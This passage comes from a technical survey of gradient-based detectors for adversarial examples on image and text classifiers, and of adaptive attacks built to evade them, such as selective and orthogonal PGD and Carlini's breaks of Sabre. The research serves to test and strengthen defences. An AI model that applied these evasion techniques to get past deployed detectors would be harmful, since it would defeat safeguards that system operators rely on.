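The alarm model would also have to change. R2-AD2's first layer has 1,000 LSTM units, and each has four weights for every number it receives. With the whole gradient of a ResNet-18 as input, that layer alone would have about 45 billion weights. A defender would have to compress the gradient or use only the gradients of the last layers, as DA3G does.

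Random noise would probably be a poor substitute for adversarial training examples. It looks nothing like an adversarial image, and if it produced mostly large gradients, the alarm model could learn to ignore small ones. The defender would have to add real adversarial images, and the model could then fail to detect attacks held out of training, as DA3G did.

To be worth computing, gradients would also have to outperform simpler signals from the same checkpoints. When Gao and colleagues gave TRAIT the checkpoints' softmax probabilities, which require no backward pass, instead of losses, detection of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 rose from 98.3% to 99.4%. A fair test would train the same alarm model separately on probabilities, activations and gradients.

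An adaptive attacker could start by running PGD against all three checkpoints at once, with the same wrong class as the target, which requires no second derivatives. If the attack succeeds with high confidence on each checkpoint, all three gradients nearly vanish. Whether the alarm model would flag such an input depends on how often clean images produce the same pattern. DA3G already had this difficulty on MNIST.

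## 2022 to 2026: newer detectors built on gradients inside the network

Confident mistakes produce almost no gradient in the finished network, and one way to catch them is to use checkpoints from training. Other methods use only the finished network but change what they compute from it. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib use an artificial label, AdvCheck differentiates the network's output instead of its loss, and GradID compares each gradient with a set of gradients from clean inputs.

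### Confounding labels

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues call their all-ones label a confounding label. They combine it with the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each logit into a probability, and with $C$ classes the loss and its derivatives are

$$J = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_k \log \sigma(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{1 - \sigma(z_k)}{C}$$

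The error for a class approaches zero only if its logit is large and positive. A classifier trained to pick one class rarely gives several classes large positive logits, so a confident prediction alone can't make this gradient vanish.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives its predicted class a logit of 9 and each other class a logit of −1. With the predicted class as the label, the largest output error is 0.0004. With the confounding label, nine of the ten errors are −0.073. If an attack pushes the logits to 27 and −3, the predicted-class error falls to about one trillionth, while the nine confounding errors grow to −0.095. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found larger gradients on adversarial images even for PGD, the attack that defeated DA3G when DA3G had not been trained on it.

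Their detector computes the squared l2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and biases in the network. It passes the list of norms, rather than the raw gradient, to a two-layer alarm model trained on clean and adversarial images. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the target model. LID is the nearest-neighbour measure of Ma and colleagues, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for each class. The semantic attack changes an image's colours.

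| Attack | Softmax confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Confounding label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| BIM | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Semantic | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Softmax confidence did little better than guessing, so the gradient norms must contain more information than a confidence threshold can use. The older methods' results on BIM and PGD are odd because the two attacks work almost identically, yet the Mahalanobis method fell from 1.00 on BIM to 0.76 on PGD. This suggests that the two sets of images differed a good deal in budget or step size. In the 2023 journal version, Lee and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19.8% on adversarial images. That figure matches the PGD row, which has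 the widest gap in this table. The Mahalanobis method did better than theirs on FGSM and BIM.

These results are for attackers who did not know about the detector, and the alarm model was trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. An adaptive attacker would avoid two of the obstacles that complicated the tests of DA3G, because the label never changes and the output errors do not fade as the target model grows confident. The attacker's search would still lose some information at the ReLU switches, since the detector uses norms from every layer.

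### AdvCheck: a gradient at one hidden layer

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses what it calls the local gradient, the derivative of the network's output for the predicted class with respect to the activations of a single hidden layer. This measures how the output would change if those activations changed, so it is neither a parameter gradient nor an input gradient. By default, the layer is the one between the convolutional and dense parts of the network. The alarm model receives every entry of the gradient, which is 512 numbers for a VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and 16,384 for an AlexNet.

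The alarm model needs no adversarial examples for training. Chen and colleagues added random noise to clean images until the target model misclassified them, then trained the alarm model to distinguish the local gradients of these noisy images from those of clean ones. For CIFAR-10 they used only ten clean images and 200 noisy ones. Noise that is just strong enough to cause a mistake should leave an image close to a decision boundary, where many adversarial examples also lie. R2-AD2 was also trained on random inputs, but most of those lay far outside the normal data. When Chen and colleagues trained the alarm model on real attacks instead of noisy images, the detection rate hardly changed and stayed above 97%.

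AdvCheck caught between 93% and 100% of adversarial images in tests on six models with eight attacks. On a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of the adversarial images from every attack and flagged no clean images. The detector ML-LOO caught 84% to 96% on the same model, flagged 14% of clean images, and took 225 seconds per image, compared with 0.35 seconds for AdvCheck. On a MobileNet trained on ImageNet, AdvCheck flagged 5% of clean images.

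AdvCheck also flagged up to 97% of the unaltered images that the target model misclassified. VGG19 misclassified 9% of its validation images, so the detector would probably flag many of these in practice. Its perfect score on clean images can therefore hold only for images the network classifies correctly.

#### Logits or probabilities?

The published definition of AdvCheck's local gradient is hard to reconcile with its results. Chen and colleagues define the network's output as the logit, its value before softmax. In a standard ResNet20, only one dense layer follows the layer they chose, so the derivative of the logit of class $c$ with respect to an activation $h_j$ is $W_{cj}$, a fixed weight. Every image that the network assigns to class $c$ would then have the same local gradient, whether or not someone had altered it. Yet AdvCheck detected 96% to 100% of the attacks on this network.

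The results make more sense if the software differentiated the probability after softmax. In that case the local gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h} = p_c \left( W_c - \sum_j p_j W_j \right)$$

where $W_j$ is the row of weights for class $j$. With two classes this equals $p(1-p)(W_1 - W_2)$. The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.55 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Chen and colleagues found that the local gradients of adversarial images were up to a thousand times larger than those of clean images, which fits this formula well.

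If this explanation is right, the local gradient on ResNet20 depends only on the output probabilities, because the weights are the same for every image. An alarm model that used the probabilities directly would have the same information and need no backward pass. VGG19 and AlexNet have several dense layers after the chosen one, so their local gradients can contain more information.

A very confident mistake would then have a tiny local gradient, just like a confident correct answer. AdvCheck's success against PGD suggests that the network was not very confident in its answers on the PGD images, perhaps because the attack stopped at the first misclassification. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports results for PGD attacks that do create confident mistakes. A detector that flags low confidence had an AUC of 0.370 at a budget of 2/255,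 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the target models were nearly always more confident about the attacked image than about the clean one.

#### The adaptive attack on AdvCheck

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the local gradient $\mu$. The attack searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\mu(x), \mu(x')) - \lambda\, L(x', y)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the local gradients of the original and altered images, $L$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ is the correct class. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on evading the detector. The last column of the table multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of successful images that AdvCheck missed.

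| Target model | $\lambda$ | Fooled the classifier | Caught by AdvCheck | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, traffic signs | 0.8 | 84.2% | 90.9% | 7.7% |
| | 1 | 84.5% | 96.3% | 3.1% |
| | 1.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 3.7% |
| | 2 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 3.3% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.8 | 90.0% | 81.6% | 16.6% |
| | 1 | 94.0% | 84.2% | 14.9% |
| | 1.5 | 92.4% | 93.2% | 6.3% |
| | 2 | 92.6% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

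The attack did best on both networks at $\lambda = 0.8$, the smallest value Chen and colleagues tried. A lower value would probably have let more images through. The two terms may also differ greatly in size, since the squared difference of two small gradients can be tiny next to a cross-entropy loss. In that case, even at $\lambda = 0.8$, the attack would put little weight on evading the detector.

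The attack had other weaknesses. It ran for only ten iterations because its success rate had stopped rising, even though ordinary PGD had fooled the same two classifiers on at least 99.9% of images. It also tried to reproduce the local gradient of the original image, which belongs to a different class from the one the attacker wants. As in the test of TRAIT, imitating clean images from the wanted class would give the attacker more freedom. If AdvCheck does use probabilities, a simpler attack would keep altering the image until the target model is as confident as it is on clean images.

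### GradID: counting the directions of gradients

Gradient Similarity and DA3G examine one input's gradient at a time, while *GradID*, from December 2025, measures the intrinsic dimension of a set of gradients. This is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in the set. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates can locate any point on it. *GradID* was based on the hypothesis that the gradients of adversarial inputs would have a lower intrinsic dimension than those of clean inputs. The proposed reason was that an adversarial input lies in a narrow dip of the loss surface, which limits the directions in which the parameters can respond.

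The dimension of a real set of gradients is unknown, so GradID estimates it from distances. The two-nearest-neighbour method finds the distance $T_1$ from each gradient to its nearest neighbour and the distance $T_2$ to the next nearest, then computes

$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{\ln(T_2 / T_1)}$$

This works because the number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly like $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. On a line, the radius must double to contain twice as many points. In ten dimensions, an increase of 7% is enough, so the next neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the nearest. Suppose three gradients each have their nearest neighbour at a distance of 1, and their next nearest at 2, 1.5 and 1.1 respectively. Their estimated dimensions are 1.4, 2.5 and 10.5.

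GradID's appendix describes averaging these values over the set, which gives 4.8 in the example. This average is fragile because a near tie between two neighbours can produce an enormous value. Under the distribution the method assumes, the expected value of a single estimate is infinite. Averaging the logarithms before inverting avoids this problem and gives 2.5. For CIFAR-10, GradID uses a different estimator with ten neighbours, which is less sensitive to a single near tie.

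#### Batches and single inputs

In batch mode, GradID estimates a single dimension for all the gradients from one source and flags the source if the result differs too much from that of a clean reference set. The intended use is federated learning, where many clients train a shared model and send their gradients to a server. GradID was tested on five simulated clients with a ResNet-50. One client sent gradients from clean images, and each of the other four sent gradients from images altered with FGSM, PGD, BIM or DeepFool. GradID was more than 95% accurate on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed similar patterns.

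The clients in this scenario know the labels of their own images, so they can compute the loss. But the attack is unusual, because a client who trains on adversarial images with the correct labels is doing much the same as a defender who uses adversarial training to make the model more robust.

Single-input mode is closer to the task of DA3G and works as follows:

1. GradID computes the last-layer gradients of a set of clean images and estimates their intrinsic dimension.
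2. It adds the gradient of the new input to the set and estimates the dimension again.
3. It flags the input if the new estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values that clean inputs produce.

GradID reached an overall accuracy of 85.4% on SVHN with a reference set of only 50 images. The next table shows the share of adversarial images it detected on CIFAR-10 and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The older detector, the best of the ten in the paper's comparison, uses a statistical measure of how central an input's activations are.

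| Attack | GradID, CIFAR-10 | Older detector, CIFAR-10 | GradID, COCO | Older detector, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.4% | 86.9% | 93.9% | 85.6% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 89.6% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| DeepFool | 92.7% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.0% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 75.8% |

The abstract's claim of detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 comes from these figures, which should be reported with a false positive rate. GradID should wrongly flag about 20% of clean images, because by construction that share falls outside the two percentiles. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

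The comparison is also hard to check. GradID cites a 2019 paper for the older detectors' results, but most of those detectors date from 2022 or 2023, so the reference must be wrong. Its PGD settings are strange too, because the step size of 0.02 is larger than the total perturbation budget of 0.01.

#### Which label does GradID use?

GradID's formulas compute the loss with the true label, which for an adversarial image is the correct class of the original picture. The single-input procedure takes this label as an input along with the image, but the label isn't available when the classifier is in use.

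The true label also makes detection much easier. Suppose the target model gives a clean image's correct class a probability of 0.98, and an attack lowers it to 0.01. The output error for that class grows from −0.02 to −0.99, so the last-layer gradient becomes far longer. With the true label, more confidence in the wrong answer lengthens the gradient instead of shortening it, which may be why GradID reached 100% on PGD while DA3G was less reliable against it.

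An unusually long gradient can change the estimated dimension even if it is not evidence of sharp dips in the loss. Suppose clean gradients lie within a distance of about 1 of each other, and a new one lies 100 away from its nearest neighbour and 100.5 from the next. The formula gives the new gradient a dimension of about 200. If the 50 reference gradients had an average dimension of 5, adding the new one would raise the average to 8.8. GradID would flag the input, even though its designers predicted that attacks would lower the dimension. The estimator with ten neighbours also gives a distant point a high dimension.

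One result counts against this explanation. GradID reports that a threshold on the gradient norm did worse than its own method on SVHN. With true labels, such a threshold should separate successful attacks from correctly classified images almost perfectly. Some of the tests may have used predicted labels instead, but the published procedure does not mention this. Rerunning the single-input test with the predicted class as the label would settle the question.

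The theory behind GradID also fits the predicted class better than the true one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) compares the loss around clean images, measured with their true labels, with the loss around adversarial images, measured with the class that the attacker wanted. A successful attack has a low loss for the attacker's class and can be at a minimum, but its loss for the true class is high, so there is no reason to expect a minimum there. The paper also reports sharp minima mainly for adversarial images that do not exploit real patterns in the data, and flatter minima for those that do. A detector based on sharpness might therefore miss some kinds of attack even if it uses the predicted class.

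GradID's designers acknowledge that they focused on attackers who do not adapt to the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Detectors from 2026

In September 2026, Babuc, in *DAPHne*, returned to a much simpler measure for medical images. DAPHne computes the l2 norm of the input gradient, with the predicted class as the label, and rescales it to a value $g$. It combines this with the target model's confidence $c$, the highest class probability, in the score

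$$S = \alpha\, g + (1 - \alpha)(1 - c)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the gradient. DAPHne flags an image if its score exceeds the scores of 98% of clean validation images, so it needs no adversarial examples and should have a false positive rate of about 2%.

Babuc tested DAPHne on 4,049 images of single cells from cervical smears and on a collection of 76 bowel lesions. It caught 84.6% of FGSM images at a budget of 2/255, 89.8% of PGD images at 4/255 and 92.3% at 8/255. It also caught 81.6% of images that a second network had generated to fool the classifier. In a comparison over several attacks, the gradient norm alone caught more images (73.4%) than confidence alone (55.9%), and combining the two with $\alpha = 0.7$ caught 86.1%. But the test split held only about 600 cell images, so a 2% false positive rate amounts to about 12 false alarms, too few to measure that rate precisely.

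Both parts of the score shrink when the target model is very confident, so a confident enough mistake should pass as clean. But in Babuc's tests, even the detector that used only confidence improved as the PGD budget grew, from an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79. The 2026 study of softmax confidence had found the opposite, with an AUC close to zero at the same budget of 8/255. Babuc's PGD took only ten small steps, which may have left many images close to the decision boundary. DAPHne has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker, who could try to evade it simply by making the model more confident in its mistake.

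Small gradients can also be a warning sign. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) studies attacks that alter an image to make it pass as part of a model's training data, rather than to change its class. The input gradient shrinks as the attack takes more steps. The paper proposes detecting these images, which a threshold like DAPHne's would miss, by their small gradient norms.

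A detector can also use gradients to choose which parts of an input to test. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) detects altered texts that fool a classifier, such as film reviews with a few words changed. GPS ranks the words by importance, using the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each word. It then hides the top 20 words, one at a time, and measures how much the network's representation of the whole text changes. A recurrent network uses this sequence of measurements to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

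Adversarial texts moved about 1.9 times as much as clean ones, whether GPS chose which words to hide by gradient or at random. Choosing by gradient still gave higher accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and target model, probably because it hid more of the words that the attacker had changed. But GPS did poorly on some held-out attacks. When trained on an attack that misspells words, it had an F1 score of 0.94 on that attack and 0.65 on one that substitutes plausible words, slightly less than a detector would score by flagging everything. A detector based on the sharpness of the loss scored 0.84 in the same test, but its score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 when Tuck and Verma moved it from business reviews to film reviews.

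Detectors that use activations set a high standard for these methods. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, November 2026) protects CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them to text. The detector uses activations from three layers, which CLIP computes anyway, and needs no backward pass. Three small networks score the activations, and the detector raises an alarm only if a separate linear classifier confirms it. Against 40-step PGD with a budget of 3/255, it caught 99.97% of successful attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images. At that rate, a stream of a million inputs with 100 attacks would produce about 270 false alarms, compared with 200,000 for GradID. However, the alarm models were trained on PGD images with the same budget, and the attacks in this test targeted only CLIP, not the detector.

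## 2020 to 2026: stronger attacks on detectors and a theoretical limit

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against attacks meant to evade it. When outside experts repeated these tests with better attacks, the defences usually failed. Few gradient detectors have had such an outside test. DLA, the forerunner of DA3G, has had one. Several of the mistakes the experts found also occur in the designers' own tests of gradient detectors.

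### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors. Almost no defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen, using only well-known techniques and simpler attacks than the designers had tried.

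One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without tailoring it to the new one. Tests of gradient detectors show the same mistake. The DA3G paper reuses the combined function $G$ from 2017, and Zhou and Patel tested ARC with two attacks that do not target the cosines it measures.

Another mistake was to minimise a loss that does not measure the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the minimum can return an input that fails as an attack. The version of $G$ printed for DA3G is inconsistent when the logits are negative.

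They recommend attacking detectors by matching features. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and alters the input until its activations in an inner layer resemble the clean image's. This doesn't require differentiating the detector's score, and it should work against DA3G because the activations determine the gradients that DA3G's alarm model takes as input.

### Why the attacker's two goals conflict

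An adaptive attacker usually minimises a weighted sum

$$L(x') + \lambda\, D(x')$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the class the attacker wants and $D$ is the detector's score, which is positive for flagged inputs. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often works badly.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the search can reach two images. Image A has a loss of 0.5, which means the wanted class has a probability of 0.61, and a detector score of −0.1. It fools both networks, and its sum is 0.4. Image B has a loss of 3, which means the wanted class has a probability of 0.05, and a detector score of −4. It doesn't fool the classifier, but its sum is lower, at −1, so the search selects it. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attacker uses the budget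 to push one score far past its threshold while the other goal remains unmet.

A different $\lambda$ could fix the example, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. As with the constant $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, there may also be no single value that works throughout the search.

The gradients of the two terms can also point in nearly opposite directions. This is likely with a good detector, because it responds to the changes that accompany a misclassification. A step towards the wrong class then makes the image easier to detect, and the next step, which makes it harder to detect, undoes the progress towards that class.

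### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues changed a few lines of PGD so that each step optimizes only one objective. Before each step, their selective version checks whether the classifier already predicts the target class. If not, the step lowers only the classifier's loss; otherwise, it lowers only the detector's score.

Orthogonal PGD follows the same rule but first removes the part of the step that would disturb the other goal. Let $u$ be the direction that best serves the current goal and $v$ the direction that best serves the other. The attack moves along

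$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

With two pixels, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(0.64, 0.48)$. This is at right angles to $v$, so a small step along it leaves the other goal almost unchanged. But it makes slower progress on the current goal. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is $c$, the step achieves $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times as much as a step of the same length along $u$, which is 80% in this example. Progress stops only if $u$ and $v$ point in exactly the same or opposite directions.

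Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken: the honeypot defence, DLA, SID and SPAM. During training, the honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier that are meant to attract attacks. It then flags inputs whose activations resemble those the patterns produce. SID compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, and SPAM examines differences between neighbouring pixels.

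The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen wrong class and escaped detection at a 5% false positive rate. The budgets are l-infinity norms, and 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

| Detector | Original tests | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37% | 100% |
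| SID | at most 9% | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | not run | 99% | 100% |

Testing only with an ordinary attack would have made the detector look effective. FGSM cut the honeypot classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector recognised the altered images with an AUC of 0.994.

The SPAM result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier. They mainly showed that the pixel differences are a poor basis for detection.

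The DLA result matters most for DA3G because the two detectors share a structure. Bryniarski and colleagues used the original code and trained models, and DLA's designers confirmed that the attack had worked. Even with a threshold that flagged half of all clean images, selective PGD succeeded in 87% of attempts at 8/255. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on one graphics processor. These results strengthen the suspicion that the attacks on DLA in Sperl's thesis failed because the search was weak.

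At the smaller budget, selective PGD did more than twice as well as orthogonal PGD against DLA. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, because another detector may need a different attack.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) responds by training the detector on attacks that are recomputed as it learns. The attacker searches for the image that raises the detector's loss most, and the defender adjusts the detector's weights to lower that loss. Metzen and colleagues tried similar training in 2017.

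### Separate goals and gradient detectors

Selective PGD would be a natural test for DA3G because it avoids one of the obstacles that confident predictions create. In a weighted sum, the alarm score's tiny derivative has little effect beside the much larger derivative of the classifier's loss. But PGD usually rescales every gradient to a step of fixed size, so when a step uses only the alarm score, a very small derivative does not slow the search unless rounding has reduced it to zero.

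How strongly the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector conflict depends on what the detector flags. If it flags long predicted-class gradients, the attack makes the image more suspicious until it crosses the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, moving in one direction serves both goals. Only the final image has to pass the detector, so the early conflict gives little protection.

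With the all-ones label of Lee and colleagues, however, a more confident mistake usually lengthens the gradient, so fooling the classifier and evading the detector still conflict after the input crosses the decision boundary. This might make their detector harder to evade than one that uses the predicted class, but nobody seems to have tested it against an attack that pursues the two goals separately.

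### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust within a budget $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier robust within $\varepsilon/2$, though the classifier may be too slow to run in practice. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly.

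Here the detector and the classifier it protects count as one system, which outputs either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, gives either the correct class or a rejection. A system that rejects everything is therefore not robust.

The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. It works as follows:

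1. It runs the detector system on $\hat{x}$. If the system gives a class, the classifier returns that class.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and returns the class of that image.

The search is bound to find something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The classifier doesn't know which of the accepted images is $x$, but it doesn't need to. By the triangle inequality, any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

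$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Within this distance, the system never accepts an image with a wrong class. The class of $x'$ must therefore be correct.

The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In the argument, clean images correspond to valid messages.

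Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$, a defender can reject any input if the classifier labels some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it differently. This gives a detector robust within $\varepsilon$, but it also rejects clean images on which the original classifier was not robust.

### Using the theorem to check claims

The theorem turns a claim about detection into one about classification, so researchers can compare the claim with results from the best robust classifiers, which outsiders have tested much more thoroughly than detectors. At half the budget, the slow classifier should reach an accuracy of at least 100% minus the sum of the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the network's error rate on clean images.

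Tramèr did this for fourteen published detectors. For twelve, the implied accuracy was higher than that of the best robust classifiers then available, although none of the papers claimed such an advance. The table shows five of the fourteen.

| What the detector used | Images and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best robust classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to nearest neighbours | MNIST, l2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
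| Typicality of the last hidden layer | CIFAR-10, l2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Logits under random noise | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Principal components and related tests | ImageNet, l-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but the comparison treats their results as if they held for every attack within the budget. Another detector was tested against adaptive attacks and supposedly withstood l2 changes of 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could simply replace one image with the other.

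The same calculation casts doubt on TRAIT, the checkpoint detector from 2025. On CIFAR-10, it missed 2.5% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255 and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. If those rates held for every attack, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 would be 96.5% minus the network's error rate on clean images. The best robust classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. The implied accuracy would be lower than that only if TRAIT's network misclassified more than 17% of clean images, and a ResNet18 usually misclassifies about 5%. A stronger attack on TRAIT therefore probably exists.

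The only reason this check can't be applied to most gradient detectors is that their designers reported an AUC instead of the pair of error rates it needs. DA3G's own adaptive test does include a success rate, which gives no reason to suspect an overstated claim but makes DA3G look weak. In the best case on MNIST, about a third of the images resisted l-infinity PGD with a budget of apparently 0.3. An adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison kept 94% accuracy at 0.25 without a detector.

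### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers can exist, and if they can, the converse result implies that robust detectors can too.

It also ignores running time. Searching every image within $\varepsilon/2$ is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of inputs, so a fast robust detector would not yield a fast robust classifier. Detection could therefore be practical even if classification stays hard. Tramèr doubts this, because current classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but still do much worse on attacked test images. A robust detector would still imply a slow robust classifier that needs no more training data than the detector, which would be surprising.

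A detector can plausibly withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can at similar accuracy. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a visible patch anywhere on an image, where researchers usually measure only the size of the patch. The proof also concerns only the strongest attack within a given distance, so a detector can still work well against attackers who don't know the detector is there.

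### Sabre: one line of code

A small programming error can make a defense look stronger than it is. Sabre, which Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Sabre is not a detector, but its designers had to solve the same problem of differentiating through an extra component. They reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

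*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out warning signs in the published results for the Sabre defense. Sabre reportedly kept about 93% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same uniform grey. On a set of speech recordings, its reported accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under PGD.

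The cause was backward-pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues had invented to break defences. The test code replaced the gradient of Sabre's filter with that of the identity function. But the filter already had a usable gradient, so the replacement only made the attack's gradient less accurate. Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

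Sabre's designers accepted this result and released three more versions of the code, which Carlini also broke:

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unnecessary substitute gradient | Remove it | 0% |
| 2 | A rounding step whose gradient pointed backwards | Add a substitute gradient | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of zero | Skip the rounding during the search | 0%, down from 90% |
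| 4 | Gradients that led to higher accuracy | Reverse the direction of each step | 4%, down from 100% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself, and the designers objected that this model needed different settings.

Responding to criticism of their tests, Sabre's designers said that accuracy was higher under attack because the filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs. They agreed that in theory no classifier could withstand a budget of 0.5, but pointed out that a particular attack might not find the necessary changes. They had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and considered an attack designed against Sabre "outside the scope of the paper". They also excluded attacks that use no gradients. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose an attack that doesn't use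 them.

A similar error can occur in tests of gradient detectors. By default, common machine-learning software treats a gradient it has already computed as a constant. If someone attacks DA3G with a weighted sum and forgets to change this setting, the detector's term has no effect on the search. The program reports no error because the classifier's term still has a derivative. The detector then appears to resist an adaptive attack, although the search targeted only the classifier.

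### A detector with a measured conflict

*A Few Large Shifts* measures how much the attacker's goals conflict for one recent detector. The detector relies on the observation that attacks tend to sharply amplify changes at a few layers of a network. In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one layer exceeded the normal range for 88% of attacked images, compared with 4% of images with harmless alterations such as cropping.

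The detector, RLT, combines two scores. Small networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, and the first score rises if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second score measures how much slight, learned transformations of the image change the prediction, relative to how much they change the activations. Training requires only clean images.

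RLT had an AUC of at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10 against attackers who didn't know about it. In the adaptive PGD test, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector alone kept a robust accuracy of only 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on the weight $\lambda$ of its score in the attacker's sum. Robust accuracy means the share of initially correct images on which the attack failed to fool the classifier or failed to evade the detector. Robust accuracy was lowest at $\lambda = 1$, the largest value tested, so a larger $\lambda$ might have lowered it further.

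On 1,000 successful PGD images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score had a median cosine of −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. The two goals conflict strongly, but at that cosine a step orthogonal to one gradient still makes 65% of the normal progress along the other. The weighted-sum attack, which does not separate the goals, still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images.

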